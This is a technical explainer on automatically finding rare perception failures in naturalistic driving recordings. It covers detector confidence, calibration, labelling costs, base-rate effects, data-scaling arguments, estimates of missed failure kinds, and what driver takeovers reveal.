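# Automated discovery of edge cases in naturalistic driving data

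## What does it mean for a perception system to be confidently wrong?

Naturalistic driving data are recordings of ordinary trips on public roads, as opposed to manoeuvres that engineers stage on a test track. Developers use software to search these recordings for edge cases, which are uncommon situations in which a driving system failed or probably would fail. They use these cases to retrain the driving system and test later versions of it. They automate the search, which they call mining, because a fleet of cars records far more footage than people can watch, and real failures make up a tiny share of it.

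Many of these failures begin in the perception system, the software that turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a description of the road, its users and its signs. The software gives some of its wrong outputs a low confidence score, so a search can look for low scores to find them. A confident error is a wrong output with a high confidence score, or a missed object that produces no output. Confident errors are the hardest failures to find in a recording because the system's log looks the same as it would if the system had made no mistake.

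### One camera frame, step by step

The front camera of a hypothetical car captures a frame on a residential street at dusk. The frame shows a parked van on the right, a cyclist ahead, and a person crossing the road with a cardboard wardrobe box that hides most of their body.

An object detector, usually a neural network, processes the vehicle's sensor data. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes the output as a list of bounding boxes, each with a label such as "cyclist" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors for driving also estimate each object's size, distance, orientation and speed.

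A detector starts with many more candidate boxes than it reports. *What's in the Black Box?* (Miller, Moghadam and colleagues, 2022) breaks a common family of detectors into four steps. The network first extracts visual features from the pixels. It then proposes regions that may contain an object. Of two widely used designs, Faster R-CNN proposes 1,000 regions for a small image and RetinaNet proposes more than 163,000. Next, the network adjusts the outline of each region and scores the contents against each of its classes, including "background". Finally, where several boxes of the same class overlap, it keeps the highest-scoring one and deletes the rest.

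A threshold then removes the low-scoring candidates. If the van scores 0.94, the cyclist 0.81 and the person with the wardrobe box 0.22, a threshold of 0.5 keeps the van and the cyclist but removes the person. A threshold that is too low keeps objects that are not there, while one that is too high removes real ones. There is no standard value. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, mention 0.3 and 0.7 as values practitioners and researchers have chosen. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tuned theirs by checking which value led to the best planned paths, and got 0.55 for one detector and 0.15 or 0.25 for another, depending on how they averaged. In one of their recorded scenes, the first detector had located a bus, but the threshold removed it because it scored under 0.55. When they restored the bus, the planned path moved closer to the correct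 one.

The surviving boxes go to a tracker, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design that uses a Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position and corrects the prediction with each new measurement. Tracking can bridge a short gap in detection, but no track starts for the person with the wardrobe box if no detection of them ever scores above the threshold.

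Next comes the hand-over to planning. In the generic pipeline that *Enhancing Predictability of Multi-Tenant DNN Inference for Autonomous Vehicles' Perception* (2026) sets out, a fusion stage merges objects, lanes, open space and the car's own position, and a planner uses the result to compute a trajectory for the steering and brakes. A lidar or radar detection may rescue the pedestrian at this stage. If it doesn't, the planner receives a street with a van and a cyclist in it, and the 0.22 is gone. (Some newer systems train one network to go from sensor data to trajectory, and these may never produce an explicit list of boxes.)

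### Confidence and calibration

Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate this with 100 predictions made at 0.8 confidence, of which 80 should be correct. They found that the average confidence of the networks of their day was well above their accuracy, while a much smaller and older design came close to matching the two. Part of their explanation is that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still lower its training loss by raising its confidence.

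The standard measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. For a detector, accuracy means the share of boxes that match a real object of the right class.

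Suppose a detector outputs 100 boxes. Sixty have an average confidence of 0.90, and 48 of those are correct, an accuracy of 0.80. The other forty have an average confidence of 0.60, and 24 are correct, an accuracy of 0.60. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. This is fairly low, but twelve boxes are still wrong at a confidence of about 0.90. Even with perfect calibration, about six of sixty boxes at 0.90 would be wrong, as would about ten thousand of a million detections at 0.99. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions, so it cannot identify which individual predictions are wrong.

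If those frames also contained twenty pedestrians who got no box, the ECE would still be 0.06, because the formula only counts boxes. Park and colleagues point out the perverse result that a detector can lower its ECE by throwing away nearly all its predictions. Boxes with scores near zero cause a related distortion, which *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists as a drawback. Most of these boxes are wrong, which matches their low scores, so a large number of them can lower the average error.

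Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime scenes only, then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The expected calibration error (ECE) of one detector, YOLO11m, fell from 0.021 in clear daylight to 0.014 at night, so by this measure its confidence became more trustworthy. But its recall for pedestrians, the share of real pedestrians it found, dropped from 0.55 to 0.36. Its precision, the share of its pedestrian boxes that were correct, barely changed (0.75 to 0.74). ECE is calculated only from the boxes a detector produces, so the pedestrians it missed did not count. The day and night images come from different datasets, so darkness may not account for the whole drop in recall, and another detector in the study, DETR, became worse calibrated at night. Still, the YOLO11m result shows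 that low calibration error is not evidence that a detector misses little.

Correcting the confidence scores afterwards does not solve the problem of confident errors. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues, citing two earlier studies, that changed conditions harm detectors' performance mainly by causing them to miss objects, and that recalibration can correct the confidence scores while accuracy continues to fall.

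### The forms of confident error

Crossing right and wrong with high and low confidence gives four combinations, here with boxes from the dusk scene before the threshold applies:

| | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The cyclist, at 0.81 | The person with the wardrobe box, at 0.22 |
| **Wrong** | A "pedestrian" that is really a picture on the side of the van, at 0.85 | A "dog" that is really a shadow, at 0.15 |

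The shadow is mostly harmless because the threshold removes it. More generally, the rest of the car can respond to a low score. Guo and colleagues suggest that when a detector is unsure whether an obstacle is present, the car should rely more on its other sensors for braking. The picture on the van doesn't get a low score, so the car has no warning at the time, and a later search of the log for low scores won't find it.

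*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses "known unknowns" for cases where a model is wrong with low confidence, and "unknown unknowns" for cases where it is wrong with high confidence. For example, a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats may rely on colour alone, because colour separates the two groups perfectly in training. It then labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence. "Unknown" here means unknown to the model, and an engineer who looked through the training pictures might predict the mistake. Such errors can cluster, since every white dog is at risk, and the paper's search method depends on that clustering. The method also needs someone to supply the true labels, because confidence scores typically do not reveal where these errors are.

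On the road, confident error takes three forms, and they differ in how much evidence they leave behind.

A detector can be confidently wrong by giving an object the wrong class with a high score. For example, it might draw a box around a person carrying a wardrobe and label it "rubbish bin" with a score of 0.9. The logged position is correct, but a planner may treat the person as an object that will stay put.

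A system can detect a *phantom object*, one that isn't there. The picture on the van is an example, and a radar echo that has bounced off a second surface can produce another. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports false pedestrians with confidence as high as 0.8. *Failing to Learn* (2017) notes that test drivers notice phantoms more easily than missed objects, since the car often stops or swerves for nothing.

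When a detector misses an object, there is no score to inspect. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) explains that a conventional detector gives a confidence for each box it draws, but no probability that the area outside the boxes is empty. The planner treats the absence of a box as free road.

Some missed objects do leave a trace inside the network, though, as the bus did. Miller and colleagues examined the objects that two detectors missed in a standard set of everyday photographs. In 58% of the misses for Faster R-CNN and 78% for RetinaNet, the network had correctly placed a region on the object and then classified it as background. These are older detectors and the photographs are not road scenes, so the percentages may not hold for current driving systems, but the finding suggests that such traces are common. A search can use them only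 if the car stored its discarded candidates as well as the final list of detections.

A system can also miss an object by detecting it too late. In one test in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), a group of models gave a stop sign an average score of about 0.05 at 25.55 metres, against a threshold of 0.75. The car needed that distance to stop, so a confident detection a few metres later would have come too late.

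### What the recordings contain

A naturalistic recording usually combines video with vehicle signals such as speed, acceleration and position, and with the driver's use of the steering, pedals and indicators. If the car has automated functions, the log also shows whether they were on and when they switched off. Development vehicles often add raw lidar and radar data and the outputs of the perception system. None of these recordings includes ground truth, the correct description of each scene, which people have to add by hand at considerable cost.

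How much the human part of the log can reveal depends on who was driving. With driver assistance, the car may steer and brake, but a person must supervise it throughout and correct it, so the log records those corrections. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to make them. Systems at "Level 3" of the industry's automation scale fall in between. They drive themselves under narrow conditions, and the human must take over when asked. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, note that the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler work only in traffic jams.

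### Edge cases, corner cases and anomalies

There is no agreed definition of an edge case, and critics dispute how companies use the term. *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines it as a novel or rare situation that needs specific design attention for the car to handle it safely. A rare situation must still come up often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. This connects edge cases to the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to matter. "Novel" covers things like electric scooters, which were new to the streets before they became common.

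Some writers distinguish edge cases from corner cases. In the version Rahmani and colleagues cite, an edge case pushes one condition to an extreme, such as very poor visibility, while a corner case combines conditions that are each normal, such as moderate rain, a bend, dense traffic and sudden braking. Their survey covers both because the literature uses the terms interchangeably. They keep "anomaly" separate, using it for data that deviate from the expected pattern. A strange object far from the road is an anomaly but not an edge case, because it poses no difficulty for the car.

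Work on perception mostly uses the term "corner case", but definitions differ. *Towards Corner Case Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Bolte, Bär and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a relevant object, in a relevant place, that the system could not predict. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts cases by how complex they are to detect, from faulty pixels through changes of weather or location, unknown objects and odd arrangements of known ones, up to patterns that only appear over a sequence of images. Schmidt and colleagues object that such lists of examples ignore what the system has learned from. They observe that one older scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, though a jam is the only place where the Level 3 cars drive themselves. They define a corner case as a sample whose probability under the training data is close to zero. By this definition, a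 foggy street stops being a corner case once the developer has trained the system on enough fog.

The training-data definition is the easiest of these to compute, which makes it attractive for mining. But none of them requires the system to have made an error.

### Rare, hard and wrong

*Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining* (Jiang, Najibi and colleagues at the driverless-car company Waymo, 2022) draws a useful distinction between rare objects and hard ones. A rare object has too few similar examples in the training data, such as an oddly shaped vehicle or a pedestrian in a Halloween costume. A hard object is ambiguous in itself, perhaps because it is mostly blocked from view or so far away that only a few lidar pulses return. More training data should help with the costumed pedestrian but will not do much for the blocked object, because the sensors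 never captured the missing information.

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that detecting inputs unlike the training data is a different task from detecting wrong predictions, and that a method can look good at the first without being the best at the second. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a model may handle an unusual input correctly and fail on one that closely resembles its training data.

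There could be three more pedestrians on the same street. The detector correctly labels the first, who is wearing a dinosaur costume, with 0.9 confidence. It draws a correct box around the second, who is almost entirely behind the van, with 0.3 confidence. It draws no box around the third, who is in plain view in an ordinary coat. A search that ranks moments by strangeness will put the pedestrian in the costume first, and one that ranks them by low confidence will put the one behind the van first, but neither ranking would bring up the third.

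## Why are rare failures hard to find without labelling by hand?

Developers can confirm that a detector missed a pedestrian in plain view only by comparing its log with ground truth, which doesn't exist for that frame until a person draws a box around the pedestrian. They would like to label only the frames that contain errors, but they can't tell which frames those are until they have labelled them. Labelling frames at random until errors turn up is impractical because labels are expensive and errors are rare.

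### What labels cost

Griffin, Gangwar and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Labeling Data for Object Detection*, estimated the cost of labelling BDD, a public set of driving images. Most of them work at Voxel51, which sells software for managing image data. They assumed that each box takes 7 seconds and costs $0.036 to label. The 70,000 training images contain about 1.29 million boxes, so labelling them all would take 2,502 hours and cost $46,327, or about $0.66 per image. If one frame in 100,000 contains a failure, labelling frames at random would take nearly 3,600 hours and cost about $66,000 for each failure found.

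The true figure is probably higher. The $0.036 is the lowest of fourteen prices that Amazon's reference page *PublicWorkforceTaskPrice* lists for a bounding-box task, and the highest is $1.20. The price is also becoming dated, since Amazon closed the service to new customers on 30 July 2026, according to its page *Training data labeling using humans with Amazon SageMaker Ground Truth*. The BDD boxes are flat outlines on single images, while boxes for lidar data also need a depth and an orientation. In the driving dataset *4DLidarOpen* (2026), people labelled 0.77 hours of driving, which took about 1.9 million boxes, and software labelled the other 10.89 hours.

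Some failures can't be seen in a single frame, so someone has to watch the video. In *RoboGaze* (2026), annotators labelled events in computer-generated clips of robots. They watched each clip once to get an overview and again to find possible events, then went through each event in slow motion to mark its start and end. Annotating a clip once took roughly 24 times its length. An uneventful drive would be faster to label, but probably not faster than real time.

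Software can label images much more cheaply than people can. Griffin and colleagues put the cost of labelling all 70,000 BDD images with a vision-language model at $0.29. But their best automatic labels for BDD had an F1 score of 0.499 against the human labels (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect). A labelling model is also a perception system, and if it misses the same pedestrian that the car missed, comparing their outputs shows no error, a problem that better models would reduce but not remove.

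Human labels contain errors too. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a common one. Annotators fit a box to an object's lidar points, but the lidar may have measured those points slightly before or after the box's timestamp. In one of the paper's examples, the difference is 20 milliseconds, during which a car at motorway speed moves about 60 centimetres. Such errors matter more when failures are rare. If the labels are wrong in one frame per thousand and the detector fails in one per hundred thousand, comparing the two will produce a hundred false failures for every real one.

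### Base rates

Mining can lower the cost by ruling out most of the frames before anyone labels them. How well this works depends mostly on the base rate, the share of all frames that contain a real failure. If $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall of the search and $f$ its false-alarm rate (the share of good frames that it flags), then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

Suppose 1 frame in 100,000 is a failure, and a search catches 95% of failures but wrongly flags 1% of the other frames. Ten million frames contain 100 failures, and the search flags 95 of them. It also flags 99,999 of the 9,999,900 good frames. A reviewer then has to check about 100,000 flagged frames, of which roughly 1 in 1,050 is a real failure.

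The same search looks very different at other base rates:

| Base rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.095% |

A search method could have 99% precision on a test set made up half of failures and still produce about a thousand false flags for each real one on ordinary recordings, where failures are much rarer. Better recall would barely help, because even with perfect recall only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be real. Reducing false alarms would help more, but the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 105,000 before half the flags were real.

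A precision of 0.1% is still useful. Reviewers would check about 1,050 frames per failure instead of the 100,000 needed with random labelling, and at the BDD price the cost of finding one would fall from $66,000 to about $700. Applying a second filter with the same error rates to the flagged frames would raise precision to about 1 in 12 and lower recall to 90%. This assumes that the two filters' errors are independent. If the same odd shadows trigger both, the second filter removes far fewer false positives.

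The 95% recall is the most doubtful number in this example. Developers measure recall against a set of known failures, which are mostly ones that somebody has already managed to find. Confident errors are likely to be scarce in such a set, so a search could score 95% on it and still miss most confident errors.

### When a sample contains no failures

A developer labels 10,000 random frames and finds no failure. This doesn't show that the failure rate is zero, but it does put a limit on it. If the true rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent frames all turn out clean is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time is given by

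$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) applies the same calculation to fatal accidents per kilometre, with a factor of 2.99 for 95% confidence and 9.21 for 99.99%.

So the 10,000 clean frames only show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which is thirty times the rate in the example above. To show that it is below 1 in 100,000, the developer would need 300,000 clean frames, which would cost about $200,000 to label at the BDD price. The frames would have to come from many different drives, because neighbouring frames are so similar that they count for far fewer independent ones. At ten frames a second, 300,000 consecutive frames cover only about eight hours of driving.

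### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes it harder to learn from failures. In *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, a comment article in *Nature Communications*, Liu and Feng (2024) argue that most driving data contain very little information about dangerous events, because these events are very rare and happen in an environment with a vast number of variables. They don't consider the shape of the distribution essential, and think that talk of a "long tail" puts the emphasis in the wrong place. They write that safety-critical perception often involves more than a million ordinary examples for each critical one, while existing methods for unbalanced data usually handle ratios below a thousand to one. A detector that mislabels an object in one frame may do no harm, but mislabelling it for many frames in a row, which is rarer still, may cause a crash.

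Their theorem puts a number on the effect. A network learns by small adjustments to its parameters, and each training example contributes a gradient, which is the direction and size of the adjustment that would improve the result on that example. Training averages the gradients over a batch. Liu and Feng divide the examples into critical ones, which make up a share $\rho$ of the data, and ordinary ones, whose gradients they assume average out to zero. They then compare two ways of estimating the average gradient: from all the examples, or with the ordinary examples' contributions set to zero. Both give the right answer on average, but the estimate from all the data is much noisier:

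$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{all examples}) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\,\mathrm{Var}(\text{critical examples only})$$

If one example in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times larger, and training needs about a million times as many examples for an equally reliable estimate. The 2024 article calls this growth "exponential", but it measures rarity on a logarithmic scale. The simpler version shown here, in which the variance grows in proportion to $1/\rho$, is from Liu and Feng's 2022 preprint.

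This is a strong argument for mining, since a developer who knew which examples were critical could avoid most of the noise. But it doesn't provide a way to find them, which Liu and Feng acknowledge is difficult. According to the preprint, a collection of crashes wouldn't be enough, because the network also has to learn from near misses in which the car did the right thing.

The theorem also assumes that ordinary examples produce gradients about as large as critical ones. Liu and Feng think this is roughly true at the start of training, when the parameters are random. Later, a network that handles ordinary driving well should produce small gradients on it, so the penalty should shrink.

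### Does more data solve the problem?

In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, give a reason why the noise might not shrink. They point out that many driving situations have several correct answers, but the recording contains only the one the driver chose. Suppose half of all drivers would wait at a certain junction and half would go. Even after a network has learned this perfectly, each new example will still push it towards "wait" or "go", and these pushes continue for as long as it trains on common roads.

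They then ask how much data a network needs to learn one rare case. Suppose the case has probability $p$, and the network trains on $T$ examples, one at a time, each described by $d$ numbers. The case comes up about $pT$ times, and every time it pushes the network in the same direction, so the signal grows in proportion to $pT$. The common examples push at random and partly cancel out, so their sum grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. About $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each random push falls along the direction that matters for the rare case, which makes the noise about $\sqrt{T/d}$. Dividing one by the other gives

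$$\text{signal-to-noise} \approx p\sqrt{Td}$$

The network can learn the case once this ratio reaches about 1, which takes about $1/(d\,p^2)$ examples. A case that is ten times rarer therefore needs a hundred times as much data. (The network also has to meet the case at least once, which takes about $1/p$ examples, so the squared penalty only bites when $p$ is smaller than $1/d$.)

To get from one case to the whole tail, they assume that rare cases follow a Zipf distribution, in which the $i$-th most common case has a probability proportional to $i^{-\beta}$. The closer $\beta$ is to 1, the heavier the tail. After $T$ examples the network has learned the cases down to some rank, and its remaining error $\epsilon$ is the combined probability of everything rarer. For a fixed $d$ this works out as

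$$\epsilon \propto T^{-(\beta-1)/2\beta}$$

With $\beta = 2$ the exponent is 1/4, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. With $\beta = 1.25$ the exponent is 0.1, so it takes 1,024 times as much.

Much of this slowness comes from the tail alone. If labels were never ambiguous and the network learned each case the first time it appeared, the same distribution would give an exponent of $(\beta-1)/\beta$, exactly twice as large. With $\beta = 1.25$, halving the error would then take 32 times as much data, compared with 1,024 times when labels are ambiguous.

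The derivation is for a synthetic model with a single hidden layer. In it, 90% of the examples are variations on one common scene with two labels, each correct half the time. The other 10% are rare cases whose labels can be set arbitrarily, so knowing the answer to one rare case need not help with another. I expect this assumption to fail first on real roads, where a network that has learned to recognise a person carrying a mattress has probably learned something about recognising a person carrying a wardrobe box.

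Ambiguity is also more typical of driving decisions than of perception. There may be two good ways through a junction, but a pedestrian is either there or not. The argument therefore applies most directly to systems that learn to drive by imitating humans, and less to a detector trained on labelled boxes. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua conjecture that deeper networks will do even worse than their model.

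They also have a commercial interest in the conclusion. A companion post from the same day, *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), uses the argument to introduce Meteor, Mobileye's in-house tool for finding failures. The post also makes a point that doesn't depend on exponents. If a system always fails to handle a motorcyclist lying in the road, the failure hardly affects its average error because the scene is so rare. Training therefore does little to correct the failure, and the average time between failures may still look acceptable.

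### Checking the exponent

As evidence that real systems learn this slowly, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua cite the "Chinchilla law", named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. They write that it has error falling as $T^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below 0.1. The original paper gives a different number. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted the loss (the training error) of a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, or word pieces, of training text as

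$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

The exponent is 0.28 for data and 0.34 for model size. An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), found exponents of 0.095 for data, 0.076 for model size and 0.050 for computing power.

One difference is that the 2022 formula includes a constant, 1.69, which Kaplan and colleagues' formula lacks. It represents the part of the loss that no amount of data can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A curve that levels off above zero looks flatter when fitted as though it approached zero. With the 2022 formula and a very large model, the total loss at ten billion tokens falls as if its exponent were about 0.08. But the error in the Mobileye derivation goes to zero with enough data, so the fair comparison is with the removable part of the loss, whose exponent is 0.28.

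This changes the worked example in the Mobileye post. At an exponent of 0.1, cutting the error a hundredfold takes $10^{20}$ times as much data. At 0.28, it takes about 14 million times as much. That is still far more than a developer could collect by driving more, so the general warning holds, but the post overstates the data needed by about thirteen orders of magnitude.

Later work supports the higher values. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the 2022 paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that the fitted exponents barely changed whichever count they used. They also note that part of the gap between the 2020 and 2022 results comes from whether the parameters that encode the vocabulary are counted. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the formula to results on another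 body of text, with the two exponents set equal, and got about 0.35.

There is also an alternative to the Mobileye explanation. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predict the data exponent from two measurable properties of text: how quickly the correlation between words fades with distance, and how much easier the next word becomes to predict as the context grows. Without using a synthetic model of the data, their predictions closely matched models they trained on two datasets. All of these exponents describe language models, and driving may well have different ones.

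### Estimating what a search missed

After a search, a developer wants to know how many failures it missed. The most direct method is a random audit, in which people label a random sample of the unflagged frames. In the earlier example, 5 failures remained among about 9.9 million unflagged frames. An audit of 10,000 of those frames would almost certainly find none. By the rule of three, the developer could then say only that the failure rate was below 3 in 10,000, which allows for up to about 2,970 missed failures. Since the search found 95 failures, its recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

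Another approach estimates the number of failures from the number of flags. If $q$ is the share of frames flagged, the base rate is

$$b = \frac{q - f}{r - f}$$

*Recovering Hidden Wildlife–Vehicle Collisions from Existing Crash Data* (2026), which applies this kind of estimate to road-crash records, credits the correction to a 2008 paper by Forman. It reports that the method can work even when a classifier is poor at judging individual records and positive cases are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, however, a small error in the false-alarm rate causes a large error in the estimate. If the developer assumes a false-alarm rate of 1% and the true rate is 1.01%, the estimated base rate is about twelve times too high, and if the true rate is 0.99%, the estimate is negative.

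Capture-recapture avoids the need to know the error rates. Biologists use it to count animals: they catch some, mark them, let them go, and see how many of the next catch carry a mark. For driving data, two search methods take the place of the two catches. Suppose that one method finds 120 confirmed failures and another finds 90, and that 30 of these are the same. The second method found 30 of the first method's 120, or a quarter. If it finds a quarter of all failures, and it found 90, then there are about 360:

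$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{120 \times 90}{30} = 360$$

Together the methods found 120 + 90 − 30 = 180 different failures, which leaves about 180 of the estimated 360 unseen. With an overlap of only 30, chance alone could easily shift the estimated total by 40 or 50 either way.

*Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) discusses the same calculation for two inspectors who check manufactured goods. The calculation needs three counts: the defects that only the first inspector found, that only the second found, and that both found. It also assumes that the inspectors work independently, meaning the second is no more likely to catch a defect the first caught than one the first missed.

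Search methods often break this condition. Suppose there are 900 failures, and the log shows signs of detector uncertainty in only 360 of them. If both methods look for those signs, they can still find 120 and 90 failures with 30 in common, and the estimate is still 360 (120 × 90 / 30). The other 540 failures, in which the detector was confidently wrong, don't affect any of the three counts.

Shared preferences do similar damage in a milder form. Let $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ be the average chances that each method finds a failure, and let $c$ be the covariance between those chances, which is positive when failures that are easy for one method tend to be easy for the other. Then the estimate comes out at about

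$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b + c}$$

which is too low whenever $c$ is positive. If the overlap in the example were 60 instead of 30, the estimate would drop to 180 in total and only 30 unseen, so two methods that resemble each other will produce a reassuring number. Methods that specialise in different failures have the opposite effect and make the estimate too high. A developer should therefore pair methods that rely on different evidence, such as a search of confidence scores and a search of drivers' braking, and treat the result as a likely minimum if they share any blind spot.

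### Kinds of failure nobody has seen

Counting individual failures can miss the point if hundreds of them have one cause. A developer may care more about how many kinds of failure are still to come. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, answers a version of this question with very simple arithmetic. The probability that the next observation belongs to a new kind is about

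$$\frac{f_1}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of observations so far and $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. If the developer sorts the 180 failures into kinds, and 36 kinds have only one example, then the next failure has about a 20% chance of being of a new kind. The reasoning is that kinds seen once were unseen until very recently, so many of them suggest that more are waiting.

*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses the estimate as a baseline and gives an upper limit that holds with probability $1-\delta$:

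$$\frac{f_1}{n} + (1+\sqrt2)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{n}}$$

The 95% limit for the 180 failures is 58%, nearly three times the estimate. With 10,000 failures, the margin would shrink to about five percentage points.

The estimate depends on how the developer divides cases into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good-Turing estimation to machine-learning systems in use, calls this choice a key step. "Person carrying a large object" may have a dozen examples as a single kind, but if the developer separates wardrobe boxes, mattresses and ladders, several kinds will have one example each, and the estimate rises. The paper also mentions a lower limit on the number of unseen kinds, which Chao published in 1984. It is usually written $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $f_2$ the number seen exactly twice. With 36 kinds seen once and 12 seen twice,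 at least 54 kinds would remain unseen.

Both formulas assume a random sample. Failures found by a search are a sample of only the failures that search can find, so a 20% chance of a new kind applies only to those failures. Like capture-recapture, the estimate excludes kinds of failure that never leave a trace.

These methods try to measure what safety engineers call the "unknown unsafe" area, which contains the hazardous scenarios that nobody on the project has identified. The term belongs to ISO 21448, the standard for the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system's abilities fall short. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) describes the standard's main goal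 as keeping unknown hazardous scenarios to a minimum.

Under the standard, engineers look for triggering conditions, which are the features of a scene that set off a hazardous response, such as low sun or a reflective lorry. A list by experts covers only the conditions they can think of. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) argues that earlier SOTIF methods did little to help engineers identify and measure new ones. Mining is meant to provide that help. Once a search finds the pedestrian with the wardrobe box, the scenario moves from unknown unsafe to known unsafe, and successful retraining can make it safe. But engineers can also misclassify a scenario. If the detector misses a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, the drive ends without incident, and engineers who rely on the log may count the scene as safe.

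## What do human takeovers reveal?

A takeover is the moment a human resumes control from the driving system. A driver who supervises the car looks at the scene directly and doesn't know what the detector has reported. If the detector misses the person with the wardrobe box and the driver brakes, the car records the braking, the switch to manual control and the time of each. This seems to provide a label without anyone having to draw a box or review the drive. It can even mark a confident error, because a driver can react to an object to which the detector gave no confidence score.

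A takeover shows when a driver intervened, but not why or which object was involved. A perception error leads to a takeover only if it changes how the car drives, or seems about to drive, and the driver notices and steps in. A search based on takeovers misses all other perception errors, which lowers its recall. Its precision is also reduced because drivers take over when they want to turn, feel nervous, or would like to drive.

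### What 16,446 takeovers contained

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) presents ADAS-TO, a public dataset of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers. The cars were of 99 models, all with driver assistance that a person must supervise. They carried recording software based on openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai. Openpilot drove the car in about a third of the clips. In the rest, the factory system drove and openpilot only recorded. Each 20-second clip is centered on the switch to manual control and combines front video with signals for the pedals, steering, speed, lane lines and the vehicle ahead.

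Most of these takeovers probably had nothing to do with a failure. Drivers took control around a turn in 4,192 clips, a lane change in 2,581, and a stop, such as for a red light or stop sign, in 3,090. Wang and Zhou used simple rules to flag these manoeuvres, and reviewers then watched the video. They kept 6,206 takeovers, or 38%, in which the driver was staying in lane or following another vehicle. This sorting involved judgement. When the team relabelled 325 clips without seeing the first labels, the new labels matched the originals in only 79.4% of cases.

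The filter may also remove real failures. If a car starts a lane change because its detector has missed a motorcycle, the driver's correction could look like part of an ordinary lane change, and the filter would discard the clip.

Wang and Zhou separately screened 5,781 takeovers at speeds above 3 metres per second for dangerous cases, using nine indicators of extreme values. One was a time-to-collision (the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed) below 2 seconds. Others included braking harder than 5 m/s², straying more than 0.85 metres from the lane centre, and steering-wheel movements among the fastest 2%. Reviewers then labelled 749 safety-related cases. The car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead in 323 of them, the road curved sharply in 122, and another vehicle cut in suddenly in 82.

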